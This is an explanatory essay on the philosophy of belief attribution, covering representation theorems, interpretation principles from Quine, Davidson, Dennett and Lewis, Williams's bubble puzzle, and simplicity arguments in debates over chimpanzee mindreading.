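The rival attributions so far have all used probabilities. Zynda, in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, points out that the agent's preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless we simply assume that the agent maximises expected utility.

Suppose we measure confidence on a scale from 1 to 10 by multiplying each probability by 9 and adding 1. Two states with a probability of 0.5 then each get 5.5. One of the two is certain to obtain, which should score 10, but their scores add up to 11. To keep the agent's preferences the same, we also change her decision rule so that she subtracts 1 from each degree of belief before multiplying it by the utility. The action with utilities 10 and 4 then scores 4.5 × 10 + 4.5 × 4 = 63, which is 9 times its expected utility of 7. Every other action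 also scores 9 times its expected utility, so she ranks the actions as before.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, use a stranger function, 1/(1 − *p*) − 2, where *p* is the probability. It turns a probability of 0 into −1, 0.5 into 0, 0.9 into 8, and 1 into infinity. They use it to challenge the philosopher David Christensen's argument that people ought to have probabilistic degrees of belief. His premise was that someone more confident of B than of A should prefer to have a prize depend on B. He thought that if her preferences also obey the usual axioms, only one probability function can meet this requirement. Meacham and Weisberg agree, but reply that any function that puts propositions in the same order meets it equally well, even if it isn't a probability function.

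This tie resembles the one between maximin and minmax regret, except that the observer changes the beliefs along with the criterion, instead of the utilities. Savage's theorem gives unique degrees of belief only after the observer has decided that beliefs are probabilities, that the agent maximises expected utility, and that utilities don't depend on the state.

### Whether the agent really has these beliefs

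Even if these decisions are sensible, the agent may not have the beliefs the theorem assigns. Meacham and Weisberg observe that a cash machine can be represented as a tireless human bank teller, but it isn't one. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of Moriarty but leaves Holmes's preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and believes a certain plan would do it, yet he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Because his preferences haven't changed, the theorem assigns him the same beliefs and desires as before.

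Meacham and Weisberg argue that anyone who calls such a mind impossible is making a further assumption about how beliefs, desires and preferences are connected. They think this assumption needs its own defence and doubt that anyone can provide one. If the assumption is an empirical claim about people, the evidence is against it. Many people would drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. In experiments, people reliably violate Savage's axioms, and Meacham and Weisberg think that rivals such as cumulative prospect theory predict choices better.

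An observer could defend expected utility by supposing that people get a special thrill from a large percentage discount. But Meacham and Weisberg argue that if utility includes every impulse and bias that affects a choice, it is only what remains of the preference after removing belief. The observer could instead define "degree of belief" as whatever number the theorem assigns. But then people who violate the axioms have no degrees of belief, and we learn nothing from the definition about the beliefs we were interested in.

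Beliefs are also connected with things other than preferences. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would still rather leave the room than brush one off the desk. An observer who relied on this preference alone might conclude that they think cockroaches are dangerous.

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek make a similar point in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007). They imagine a Zen monk who is indifferent between all outcomes. He can still be more confident of rain than of snow, but none of his preferences show it. Savage's theorem doesn't apply to him, because one of its axioms requires at least one strict preference. If we represent him by giving every outcome the same utility, every probability function fits his preferences. Eriksson and Hájek conclude that we should treat degrees of belief as a basic notion instead of defining them through preferences.

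These objections most weaken the claim that preferences determine what someone believes. They matter less to an observer who only wants to predict an agent that obeys the axioms, as a well-designed machine might. For people, the choice of decision theory can change which beliefs the observer attributes. If a man pays a lot for a lottery ticket, an observer who assumes expected utility may conclude that he overestimates his chance of winning. Another observer, who thinks that people give small probabilities too much weight when they choose, can conclude that he believes the correct odds.

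### Simplicity and explanation as tie-breakers

One reply to Zynda's argument is that the different numbers describe the same state of mind, as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperature. Meacham and Weisberg attribute to Zynda the view that only what all the representations share is real. This includes whether the agent thinks A more likely than B, but not how much more likely.

The laws of probability then reduce to rules about order. For example, suppose only one of rain, snow and hail can fall. Someone who thinks rain is more likely than snow must also think "rain or hail" is more likely than "snow or hail". These rules exclude some theories of rational belief, but they are weaker than the usual laws.

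Meacham and Weisberg think this gives up too much, because the sizes of differences in confidence help explain what people do. Nobody needs to think about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien. Choosing whether to stake it on Bush or Dick Cheney being an alien takes a little longer, presumably because the two are much closer in likelihood. If two propositions are close enough in likelihood, someone may bet on the less likely one out of habit. On an order-only view, we also can't say that one person is more confident of something than another, which is often why only one of them agrees to it.

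This argument can break some ties but not others. The scale from 1 to 10 keeps equal differences equal, so it could be just another notation. Meacham and Weisberg's function makes equal differences unequal. A rise in probability from 0.5 to 0.6 takes it from 0 to 0.5, while a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 takes it from 3 to 8. If people deliberate for less time when the difference in confidence is larger, then timing their decisions could provide some evidence, beyond the preferences that the theorem uses, about which scale fits better.

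Patrick Maher offers a more general standard in *Betting on Theories* (1993). He holds that probabilities and utilities are correctly attributed if they belong to an overall interpretation that makes better sense of the person's preferences than any rival does. Expected utility does well by this standard. Its rule is short, whereas someone using Meacham and Weisberg's function would have to convert each degree of belief *b* back into a probability, 1 − 1/(*b* + 2), before multiplying it by a utility.

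Simplicity is a reasonable guide to notation but weaker evidence about a mind. The rule for the odd function looks complicated because we have written it in terms of probabilities. Simplicity also doesn't settle the tie over state-dependent utilities, at least for the trader, because the dollar and yen attributions are equally simple, each in its own currency. An observer who preferred one would have to argue that it describes outcomes in the right terms, as David Lewis did when he held that some contents are more natural than others.

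### The counterpart for all-or-nothing beliefs

Brafman and Tennenholtz prove a representation theorem for maximin that doesn't use probabilities. The agent considers every world it can't rule out, and the observer knows the agent's policy, meaning what it would do in every state of information. They ask whether some utilities would make maximin produce that policy. If there are only two actions, such utilities exist for every policy with the union property.

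Their example is a policy for wearing a sweater. The agent wears one if it knows that the weather is cold, or that it is either cold or mild, and otherwise goes without. These utilities, which are not Brafman and Tennenholtz's own, reproduce the policy:

| | Cold | Mild | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wear the sweater | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Go without | 1 | 3 | 3 |

With more than two actions, the policy must also satisfy a condition similar to transitivity. Suppose someone's choices under uncertainty show that she minds jogging in warm weather more than skiing in the rain, and skiing in the rain more than walking in the snow. Then she must mind jogging in warm weather more than walking in the snow. So if she would rather walk when it's warm and jog when it's snowing, she must walk when she doesn't know which it will be.

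The theorem shows that suitable utilities exist, but not that they are unique. In the sweater table, going without a sweater on a hot day could be worth 1 instead of 3, and the agent would make the same seven choices. This is more than a change of scale, because the agent now likes a hot day without a sweater less than a mild day with one.

A change in beliefs can also be offset here by a change in utilities, as in the earlier example of the woman who enjoys rain. Savage rules this out by giving each outcome a single utility. Brafman and Tennenholtz let utility depend on both the action and the world, because an observer sees an agent choose actions, not outcomes. They leave it as a challenge to prove a similar theorem with utilities assigned to outcomes.

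Brafman and Tennenholtz also argue that utilities have no meaning apart from a decision criterion. Suppose one action is worth 1 in each of 100 worlds, and another is worth 1,000 in 99 of them and 0 in the last. An agent that uses maximin chooses the first, which seems foolish if the numbers are dollars. But if an observer worked out the numbers by assuming that the agent uses maximin, the 0 means only that the agent avoids the second action when that last world is possible.

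A maximin model can be useful even if it is not unique, because it is compact. With 20 possible worlds, there are 1,048,575 states of information, and a full list of the agent's policy needs an entry for each. If the agent has two actions, a table of 40 utilities can replace the list.

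## Charity, rationality and natural content as rules of interpretation

Savage's theorem applies only to agents whose preferences obey his axioms, and most people's don't. Philosophers of interpretation have proposed looser rules for ordinary people that also take account of what they say. An interpreter might assume that a person is mostly right, that she thinks as the interpreter would in her place, that she believes what she ought to believe, or that her thoughts concern ordinary things rather than bizarre ones. These rules can lead to different attributions, and each leaves some tied. Philosophers disagree about whether such rules help us find out what someone already believes, or are part of what makes it true that she believes it.

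### Rival translations

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist translating an unknown language without a dictionary. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but "undetached part of a rabbit" would fit just as well, because whenever one is in view, so is the other. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but only after translating the local expression for "is the same as". Someone who prefers the second translation can translate that expression as "is part of the same animal as".

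Quine concluded that two complete translation manuals could both fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still be incompatible. He called this the indeterminacy of translation, and held that there is no fact about which manual is right. Because we learn people's beliefs largely from their words, belief attribution may be indeterminate too.

In *Reply to Bernard Williams' "Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline"*, Hilary Putnam recalls a more extreme case of Quine's, in which the name "Tabitha" refers either to Quine's cat or to the whole cosmos minus the cat. For the second translation, the interpreter reinterprets the rest of the language to match. If "is asleep" now applies to the cosmos minus a sleeping thing, "Tabitha is asleep" is true in exactly the same circumstances as before.

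This case is less serious for belief attribution than it looks. If we represent a belief as a set of possible worlds, we attribute the same belief under both translations, because both make the sentence true in the same worlds. The translations differ only in what one word refers to. Quine's claim about whole translation manuals is stronger, since it allows rival translations of a sentence that are not equivalent.

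### Evidence about a belief, or part of having it

Williams (2016), in *Representational Scepticism*, starts from a statement that everyone can accept: Karl has certain beliefs and desires exactly when the correct interpretation of him attributes them to him. Most people would say that the interpretation is correct because Karl already has those beliefs. On that reading, a rule of interpretation gives evidence about what Karl already believes, and a tie between interpretations means only that the interpreter doesn't know which belief he has.

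Interpretationists hold instead that Karl has his beliefs because the best interpretation, by the right rules, attributes them to him. On this view, if two interpretations tie for best, there is no fact about which set of beliefs he has.

Interpretationists can't test a rule on agents whose beliefs are already known, because on their view there is no independent answer to check it against. Instead, they have to explain why these rules, rather than others, define belief, and state the rules without presupposing the beliefs the rules are meant to explain.

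### Charity and humanity

Under Donald Davidson's principle of charity, an interpreter should attribute to a speaker beliefs that are coherent and mostly true by the interpreter's own standards. The interpreter starts out knowing which sentences the speaker accepts and in what circumstances, but not what her words mean or what she believes. In an example of Davidson's, a ketch sails past and your companion admires the "yawl", a similar boat with its rear mast in a different position. He may have misjudged where the mast is, or he may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, charity favours the second explanation, because it makes his belief true.

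Charity can also rank belief sets. Under maximin, the woman who took her umbrella to stay dry could have any of the four belief sets that contain rain. If the day is in fact sunny, {rain} and {rain, cloud} are false, and charity rules them out. {sun, rain} and the set of all three worlds are both true, so they tie if being "mostly right" only means avoiding false beliefs. If it also means having as many true beliefs as possible, charity selects {sun, rain}, which adds the true belief that the day won't be cloudy.

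Now suppose the woman has heard a confident forecast of rain and hasn't looked outside. Anyone in her position would expect rain. Under Richard Grandy's principle of humanity (1973), the interpreter should attribute a pattern of beliefs and desires as similar as possible to the interpreter's own, given the subject's circumstances. The principle therefore favours {rain}, which charity ruled out.

Grandy's own example has the same structure. Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The man in front of him is not a philosopher and is drinking water from a martini glass. The only man actually drinking a martini is a philosopher out in the garden, where Paul can't see him. Under the principle of charity, we would read Paul's remark as a true statement about the man in the garden. Under the principle of humanity, we would attribute to Paul an understandable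 mistake about the man in front of him, which is surely the better explanation of why he spoke.

A rule based on knowledge would also avoid charity's odd result. Siantonas (2023) proposes that the correct interpretation of an agent is the one on which they are best disposed to know things. A belief about the man in the garden would be true by luck, so it wouldn't count as knowledge, and the rule would give no reason to prefer it.

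The principle of humanity also leaves ties, because the attribution depends on the interpreter. A nervous interpreter who imagines hearing the forecast may become certain of rain, while a calmer one may still take seriously the possibility of a cloudy day without rain. The first would attribute {rain} to the woman, and the second would attribute {rain, cloud} to her.

The principle of charity, when treated as evidence, is a claim about how reliable people are. This claim is plausible for beliefs about what is in front of them, but less so for answers to puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. The principle of humanity assumes that the interpreter and the subject have similar minds, which is reasonable for a neighbour but doubtful for a machine.

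Davidson gave charity a larger role. He argued that a person can be wrong about something only if she is right about much else, since otherwise nothing makes her mistake a mistake about that thing. Elliott, in *Radical Misinterpretation*, takes Davidson to hold that having certain beliefs just is being interpreted as having them by principles like charity. Davidson also said that his wider use of charity leaves much less indeterminacy than Quine found. Putnam objects that charity only tells an interpreter how to translate into her own language. If nothing settles what her own word "Tabitha" refers to, she can't settle what a speaker's word refers to by matching it to hers.

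The principle of humanity faces a similar difficulty if it is meant to define belief. In *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, Schwarz (2006) points out that a theory of what gives mental states their content shouldn't refer to the content of our own mental states. He suggests replacing "people want roughly what we want" with a list of particular principles, such as that nobody has a basic desire for a saucer of mud. This removes the circularity, but someone then has to say which principles belong on the list.

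### What the agent ought to believe

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes the intentional stance as a procedure for prediction. The observer treats the agent as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly. The observer should ask what would be reasonable rather than what he would do himself, so an observer who knows that he panics easily should not assume that others do.

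Dennett's main rule is to attribute to an agent all the truths that its experience has made available and that matter to its interests. A man in a crowded room knows where the door is, but probably not the ratio of people wearing spectacles to people wearing trousers, although he could easily find out. Dennett suggests that at least ninety per cent of a person's beliefs would fall under this rule, if beliefs could be counted. False beliefs need a special history, which consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the barstool also believes, correctly, that he is in a bar, that the stool is a yard away and that he seems to see a snake on it.

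An observer can apply this strategy to anything. Dennett gives the example of the lectern in his lecture room. If we suppose that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, we correctly predict that it won't move. He doesn't count the lectern as a believer, because we already knew what it would do and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. For something to count as a believer, the strategy has to yield predictions that we couldn't easily get otherwise, as it does with people, animals and chess computers.

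According to Dennett, to believe something is just to be a system whose behavior can be reliably predicted from the intentional stance, and whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief. This is an interpretationist view, but he denies that it makes belief subjective. People can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it works on a given system is an objective fact.

It also helps explain why ties between interpretations become rarer in complicated agents. We could connect a simple thermostat to a water tank or a train, and it would regulate the water level or the speed just as well, so nothing in its internal organisation makes its states about temperature. If we give it eyes to see people shivering, ears to hear their complaints, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying fuel, it will work in fewer and fewer other settings. Dennett thinks that eventually only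 one interpretation is left in practice, although others always remain possible in principle.

### Two patterns in the same behaviour

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argues that two interpretations could both be good and still disagree. He starts with dot pictures of five black bars in which random noise has changed some of the dots. He counts a pattern as real if it allows a shorter description of the picture than listing every dot, even if the description has to mention exceptions.

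Jones and Brown then bet on what comes next in such data. Jones uses the plain bars and allows for many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise and makes errors only 5% of the time, but his calculations take longer. Jones can therefore place more bets and may win as much money as Brown or more. Dennett thinks both patterns are real, and that the choice between them depends on how much errors matter and how much effort the observer can spare.

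The same can happen when Jones and Brown interpret a woman called Ella. Suppose, with made-up figures, that each makes 100 predictions. They agree on 80 and are right about 74 of those. They disagree on the other 20, and each is right about ten, so both score 84. If Brown's ten successes had something in common, such as all being about food, Jones could use Brown's interpretation for food and his own for everything else, and do better than with either alone. Dennett claims that the successes may have no such common feature.

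Such a tie persists as new behaviour comes in, even though the two attributions often predict different things. The tie depends on both attributions being imperfect, and an observer who insisted on an exact fit would reject them both.

The disagreements can be serious. Brown may predict that Ella will kill herself while Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can count his error as noise, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. A closer look at the last moments before her death would have favoured Brown, but Dennett replies that this means leaving the intentional stance for a more detailed physical description. Anyone responsible for Ella's safety should care far more about predicting her suicide than her dinner order, and might rightly prefer to use Brown's interpretation for that reason, but this isn't evidence that it describes her beliefs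 better overall.

Dennett accepts that no deeper fact settles which interpretation gives Ella's real beliefs. But he thinks an interpretation fails if its defender has to invent ever stranger excuses, such as that someone mistook the bullets in a gun for foil-wrapped chocolates. Davidson compares rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Dennett thinks this comparison makes the indeterminacy look too harmless, because using different temperature scales never leads people to expect different weather.

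Dennett also mentions two observers who agree on everything a machine will do but describe it as running different programs. Each treats as malfunctions some operations that the other treats as correct. He again says there is no answer to which program the machine is really running.

### The realist reply

A realist can answer that Ella has particular beliefs, which Jones and Brown may be unable to discover. Dennett discusses Jerry Fodor's view that beliefs are sentence-like structures in the brain. If Fodor is right, a person resembles the program that printed the bars. The program produced a perfect pattern, which noise then obscured, so anyone who could read the program would know the original pattern.

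Dennett shows that similar pictures can also be made from dots that cluster loosely around five positions. He repeatedly applies a simple procedure that changes small groups of dots to match the majority. The clusters gradually sharpen into bars, although no step specified a bar with sharp edges. Likewise, a person's behaviour might seem to come from definite beliefs because language forces vaguer states into definite sentences.

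Whether people resemble the first program or the second is an empirical question, and we can't settle it by pointing to the success of ordinary predictions. Dennett concludes only that Fodor's view goes well beyond the evidence, not that it is false. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, calls the case that there could be much indeterminacy "unanswerable", but says he has no idea how much there actually is. In *True Believers*, Dennett thought that radically different but equally good interpretations were practically negligible for human beings.

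### Agents who reason imperfectly

In Dennett's procedure, the observer first assumes that the agent is perfectly rational, so that it believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never contradicts itself. The observer then weakens this assumption as needed. In *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, Jago objects that the starting point attributes far too much to the agent and that nobody has given a satisfactory method for revising it.

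For example, on this assumption, a student who wants to answer the questions correctly in a first-year logic exam should do very well, but few students get full marks. The assumption also implies that someone who knows the axioms of arithmetic believes every theorem that follows from them, so no proof could surprise her. This is the problem of logical omniscience again. Jago says that a person is committed to these consequences, meaning that she would have to accept them or change her mind about something else, but that she need not believe them yet.

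He considers two ways to scale rationality down. One, based on work by Jaakko Hintikka, gives each agent a level of logical skill, measured by how many nested expressions like "every" and "some" she can handle. But this still credits everyone with all the logical truths that don't involve such expressions. It also assumes that an agent's skill is uniform, whereas a mathematician may prove a hard theorem and then have trouble with an apparently simpler corollary.

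The other way removes the beliefs that take the most steps to justify. This requires knowing how the agent reached each belief. Suppose she believes that the shop is open, that the lights are on, and that if the shop is open, the lights are on. She may have inferred that the lights are on from the other two beliefs, or she may have seen the lights and inferred the conditional. The same three beliefs fit both histories, so we can't tell from them how much reasoning to credit her with.

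Jago would not attribute to someone a belief that she couldn't assent to, given her limits. This restriction makes the rule a better guide to what people believe, but it makes a unique attribution harder to reach. People can fall short of perfect rationality in many ways, so the observer has to infer the agent's limits as well as her beliefs.

### Plus, quus and natural content

Even a perfectly rational agent may mean or believe something bizarre. In Saul Kripke's 1982 example, someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. We naturally think that by "plus" she means addition, but she might mean "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Every answer she has given is correct on both interpretations.

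Asking her for 68 plus 57 would break this tie, since addition gives 125 and the rival rule gives 5. But we can move the point where the rival rule departs from addition from 57 to a number so long that nobody could write it down in a lifetime. No calculation she could perform would then separate the two interpretations. Charity doesn't help, because both interpretations make all her answers true. The principle of humanity favours addition if the interpreter means addition, but the same question arises about what the interpreter means.

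David Lewis proposed that some contents are more eligible than others because they are more natural. He thought that the properties in basic physics are the most natural, and that other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of these are. This is close to preferring the shortest description, except that physics, not the observer, fixes the language. An interpreter should therefore attribute the concept of addition rather than a contrived (or "gerrymandered") one like quus.

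Naturalness was only part of Lewis's theory of belief. Elliott explains that the theory had two kinds of principle. Principles of fit connect mental states to their causes and effects. In a simplified version, the interpreter looks for probabilities and utilities such that, whatever evidence the agent might receive, she would update the probabilities on it and act to maximise expected utility. Principles of humanity mainly break ties between interpretations that fit equally well. They are broader than Grandy's principle, and cover which basic desires are intelligible, which hypotheses people find plausible before they have evidence, and how natural the contents are.

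These principles exclude different attributions. In Schwarz's example, Mary orders mushroom soup. One interpretation is that she wants a saucer of mud and believes that ordering the soup will get her one. That desire is strange, but mud is hardly less natural than mushroom soup, so a naturalness rule doesn't exclude this interpretation. Such a rule does count against the interpretation that she wants soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking.

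Lewis thought that eligibility is part of what makes an attribution true, not just evidence that it is true. Yet Elliott reports that he also called himself a "robust realist", because he took beliefs to be inner states that cause behaviour. A state's meaning depends on the role it typically plays in members of the agent's kind. Karl might therefore believe that he is a fool even though the best interpretation of Karl alone wouldn't include that belief, because he is in a state that plays the role of that belief in other people. On this view, a full record of one person's behaviour may not be enough to attribute beliefs to him correctly.

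### The bubble puzzle

Lewis thought that without a rule about content, rationality would leave people's beliefs wildly indeterminate. Williams developed Lewis's brief argument for this into what he calls the bubble puzzle. In the puzzle, Karl sees a pile of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw, out of reach. He hits the near end so that the notes will fly up and he can catch them. The ordinary explanation is that he believes he lives in a normal world and wants to be rich in it.

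According to a rival explanation, Karl believes that things behave normally only within a few hundred miles of him, and he wants to be rich in a world like that. He gives almost no probability to normal worlds and doesn't care what happens in them, but he would still hit the seesaw.

To extend this to all of Karl's behaviour, Williams pairs each world with a twin that is identical inside the bubble but different outside it, where there might be nothing at all. The bubble is large enough to contain everything Karl perceives and directly does. No evidence he could receive or action he could take distinguishes a world from its twin, so the interpreter can swap the two worlds' probabilities and utilities without changing what Karl would do.

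Williams tests this swap on someone deciding whether to announce progressive taxation. She is nearly sure that the world is uniform, but there is a small chance of hellfire outside the bubble. (His probabilities add up to 0.98, so the table changes two of them from 0.48 to 0.49.)

| World | Original probability and utility | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Hellfire outside, she announces | 0.01, −100 | 0.49, 10 |
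| Uniform, she announces | 0.49, 10 | 0.01, −100 |
| Hellfire outside, she doesn't | 0.01, −100 | 0.01, −100 |
| Uniform, she doesn't | 0.49, 0 | 0.49, 0 |

In Jeffrey's evidential decision theory, an agent weights each outcome by its probability given the action. If she announces, the two possible worlds have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.98, both before and after the swap. The value of announcing is therefore 0.02 × (−100) + 0.98 × 10 = 7.8 in both cases, and the value of not announcing is −2, so the two attributions predict the same choice.

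Causal decision theory gives a different result. It uses the overall probability of each background condition, because a tax announcement can't affect whether there is hellfire. Before the swap, the probability of hellfire is 0.02 and announcing is still worth 7.8. After the swap, the probability is 0.5, so announcing is worth −45 and not announcing is worth −50. She would still announce, but the advantage of announcing falls from 9.8 to 5. If announcing also lowered her utility by 7, only the original agent would still do it.

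Lewis favoured causal decision theory, under which the swap he proposed doesn't work. Williams repairs the argument by swapping the backgrounds as a whole. In the table, this means also exchanging the two worlds in which she doesn't announce. The probability of hellfire is then 0.98, but the value of announcing is 7.8 again and the value of not announcing is −2, so she makes the same choices as the original agent.

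The representation theorems of decision theory don't rule this out, because they assume preferences over a much wider range of options than people ever have. Williams remarks, for example, that nobody can choose whether a fly on Alpha Centauri keels over. Zynda's alternative scales change only how we measure Karl's confidence, but the bubble attribution changes what he thinks exists. We could therefore choose among the scales by settling on units or notation, but that wouldn't rule out the bubble attribution.

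Where the bubble ends depends on what counts as evidence. If Karl's evidence consists only of his own sensations, the bubble includes only Karl. If he directly perceives distant stars, the bubble has to include them too, but something will still lie beyond it.

### Replies to the puzzle

One could accept that Karl's thoughts are only about his experience and deny that anything exists beyond it. Williams compares this to the philosopher George Berkeley's idealism, which treats objects as constructions out of experience. On this view, the ordinary attribution and its rival differ only in notation. Few people would adopt such a theory of reality to avoid a problem about belief.

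Another option is to stop starting from interpretation and look for a different account of what gives beliefs their content. Williams is more sympathetic to adding rules, as Lewis did, although he thinks this is harder than most philosophers have acknowledged. In his later book *The Metaphysics of Representation*, which Adam Pautz discusses in a symposium, the best interpretation must make the agent's beliefs and choices coherent and also make her respond well to reasons. Someone with ordinary evidence who concludes that nothing exists beyond the next few hundred miles may be coherent, but she is not reasoning well.

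If such a rule is used to define belief, it can exclude the bubble attribution outright. It is weaker as evidence, because the bubble attribution predicts everything Karl does and says. An observer who thinks that Karl probably believes in a normal world, and that this is a fact independent of interpretation, needs evidence beyond Karl's behaviour, perhaps about how his brain works.

In *Eligibility and Inscrutability* (2005), Williams argues that naturalness also has severe limitations as a remedy. A definition of "cat" or "soup" in terms of basic physics would be enormously long, while arithmetic needs only a few basic notions. A rule that rewards short definitions may therefore favour an interpretation on which people who seem to talk about cats are talking about numbers.

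Lewis may not have held the view usually credited to him, that a word means the most natural property that roughly fits how people use it. Weatherson describes this "orthodox" reading in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*. Schwarz argues that Lewis defended something like it only in reply to Putnam, on Putnam's own assumptions. In Lewis's own theory, people's expectations and intentions determine the conventions of their language, and these conventions determine what sentences mean. Naturalness helps to fix the content of those mental states, and it affects language directly only for sentences too long for anyone to use.

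Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride reject Schwarz's account and cite Lewis's letters as decisive evidence against it. Schwarz replies in *Lewis on magnetism* that the letters are compatible with his reading. He thinks the strongest evidence against it is a footnote that Janssen-Lauret and MacBride don't mention, where Lewis wrote that some things are by nature more eligible than others to be "referents or objects of thought".

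The dispute is mainly about word meaning, and both sides accept that Lewis used naturalness to constrain the content of thoughts. Schwarz doubts that he needed it even for thoughts. A desire for soup that turns into a kangaroo is at least as odd as a desire for mud, so a principle that people don't have such odd desires would exclude both, without any theory of which properties are natural.

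## Simplicity arguments about animal minds

Someone who interprets Karl or Mary can ask them questions and assume that their minds are like her own. Researchers who study animals can do neither, so they have often used simplicity to choose between rival attributions. Their longest dispute is about chimpanzees. A low-ranking chimpanzee may leave food alone when a dominant one is facing it. If she does this because she believes that he sees the food, researchers call her a mindreader. If she has no idea of seeing and only expects dominants to take food they are facing, researchers call her a behaviour-reader. Supporters of each explanation have said that theirs is simpler.

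### Morgan's canon

The best-known rule for such cases is Morgan's canon, which the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894). Under this rule, an observer may never attribute an action to a "higher psychical faculty" if one that "stands lower in the psychological scale" could have produced it. People usually rank thinking about behaviour below thinking about another's mind, so the canon requires the observer to interpret the chimpanzee as a behaviour-reader.

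Many people have treated Morgan's canon as a preference for simple explanations, as Fitzpatrick notes in *The Primate Mindreading Controversy*, but "lower" doesn't mean "simpler". A rat that runs a maze with forty turns may have learned forty separate associations, or it may have a mental map of the maze and know where the exit is. Associations rank lower on most people's scale, but explaining the rat's behaviour with them requires a list of forty. Morgan granted that explaining an animal's behaviour by reason may often seem simpler, but replied that a simple explanation need not be true.

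### Counting links

Andrew Whiten's *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?* (1996) gives an argument from economy that favours the higher faculty. In a made-up case, a chimpanzee called Zoe wants to predict what another, Max, will do about some hidden food. Four cues are relevant: Max watched someone hide the food, he found it there earlier, he has just sniffed at the spot, or he keeps looking at it. From any of these, Zoe can predict that he will go straight to the food, chase others away from it, ignore other hiding places and come back later.

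If Zoe links every cue directly to every prediction, she needs 4 × 4 = 16 links. She could instead link each cue to one inner state, "Max knows where the food is", and link that state to each prediction. She then needs only 4 + 4 = 8. Psychologists call such a state an intervening variable, and Whiten says that it offers "economy of representation". The saving depends on how many cues and predictions there are:

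| Cues | Predictions | Direct links | Links through one inner state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 8 |

With *m* cues and *n* predictions, the inner state reduces the number of links when *mn* > *m* + *n*, or equivalently when (*m* − 1)(*n* − 1) > 1. This requires at least two of each and at least three of one.

This count assumes that all links take the same amount of learning. If a link to or from the idea of knowledge takes more than twice as much learning as a link between two things Zoe can observe, her eight links take more learning in total than the sixteen. Heyes (1998) objects in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates* that nobody has defined or measured simplicity for an animal well enough to compare the two abilities. Even if someone did, we would still need a reason to expect the simpler process in this case. The count also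 doesn't establish what the inner state is. It could be "Max has been near the food with nothing in the way", which is not a thought about his mind.

Experimenters can look for a difference between having the inner state and having only direct links. Suppose Zoe learns a fifth sign that Max knows where the food is. If she has the inner state, she needs only one new link to make all four predictions, whereas with only direct links she must learn four. The two attributions are therefore tied only temporarily, at least in this simple form. In a commentary published with Heyes's article, Whiten says that experimenters should vary both the cues and the predictions, because an animal that always has to make the same prediction may know a rule for only that one. He doubts that a single experiment could settle the matter.

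Fewer links may also help Zoe predict better. If she has to adjust sixteen links separately, each depends on fewer past cases, and coincidences can distort it more. The Akaike information criterion in statistics reflects a similar point. It penalises a model for each number that has to be adjusted to fit the data, because models with many such numbers tend to fit accidents in old data and predict new data badly. Hayley Clatterbuck applies this reasoning to the chimpanzees' own models of behaviour, and The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Hayley Clatterbuck* (2015) reports her conclusion that mindreading models have an adaptive advantage. That advantage is a reason why mindreading could have evolved, but it doesn't show that it did, since many useful abilities never evolve.

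### Parsimony across related species

Comparing species can also favour attributing the higher faculty. The primatologist Frans de Waal argues that when humans and chimpanzees behave alike, the simplest evolutionary explanation is that both inherited the same mechanism from a common ancestor. Otherwise, two different mechanisms must have evolved separately and happened to produce similar behaviour. So if humans behave a certain way because they think about what others see, we should attribute the same thoughts to chimpanzees that behave that way.

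Sober (2018), in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, agrees that de Waal's explanation needs fewer evolutionary changes but doubts that this makes the explanation more probable than its rival. He accepts only that a trait's presence in humans raises the probability that chimpanzees have it too. A rise from 10% to 20%, for example, would still leave the trait unlikely in chimpanzees.

Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, also think that shared ancestry can't settle the question, because it doesn't show whether mindreading evolved before or after the human and chimpanzee lineages separated about six million years ago. Human minds have clearly changed since then, as language shows. Heyes adds that rodents, birds and even arthropods do some of the things that people treat as signs of mindreading in primates, so one could equally argue that a simpler mechanism explains the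 behaviour in all these animals, including primates.

### What another chimpanzee can see

Early experiments suggested that chimpanzees don't understand seeing. In 1996, Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy let chimpanzees beg for food from one of two people, only one of whom could see them. The chimpanzees begged just as much from someone with a bucket over her head. But wild chimpanzees compete for food much more than they ask for it, so Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello thought the animals might have misunderstood the task.

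In 2000, Hare and colleagues put a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee on opposite sides of a room with two pieces of food. Both animals could see one piece, but a barrier hid the other from the dominant. Dominants usually take all the food they can and punish subordinates who challenge them. The subordinates, who got a slight head start, mostly went for the hidden piece.

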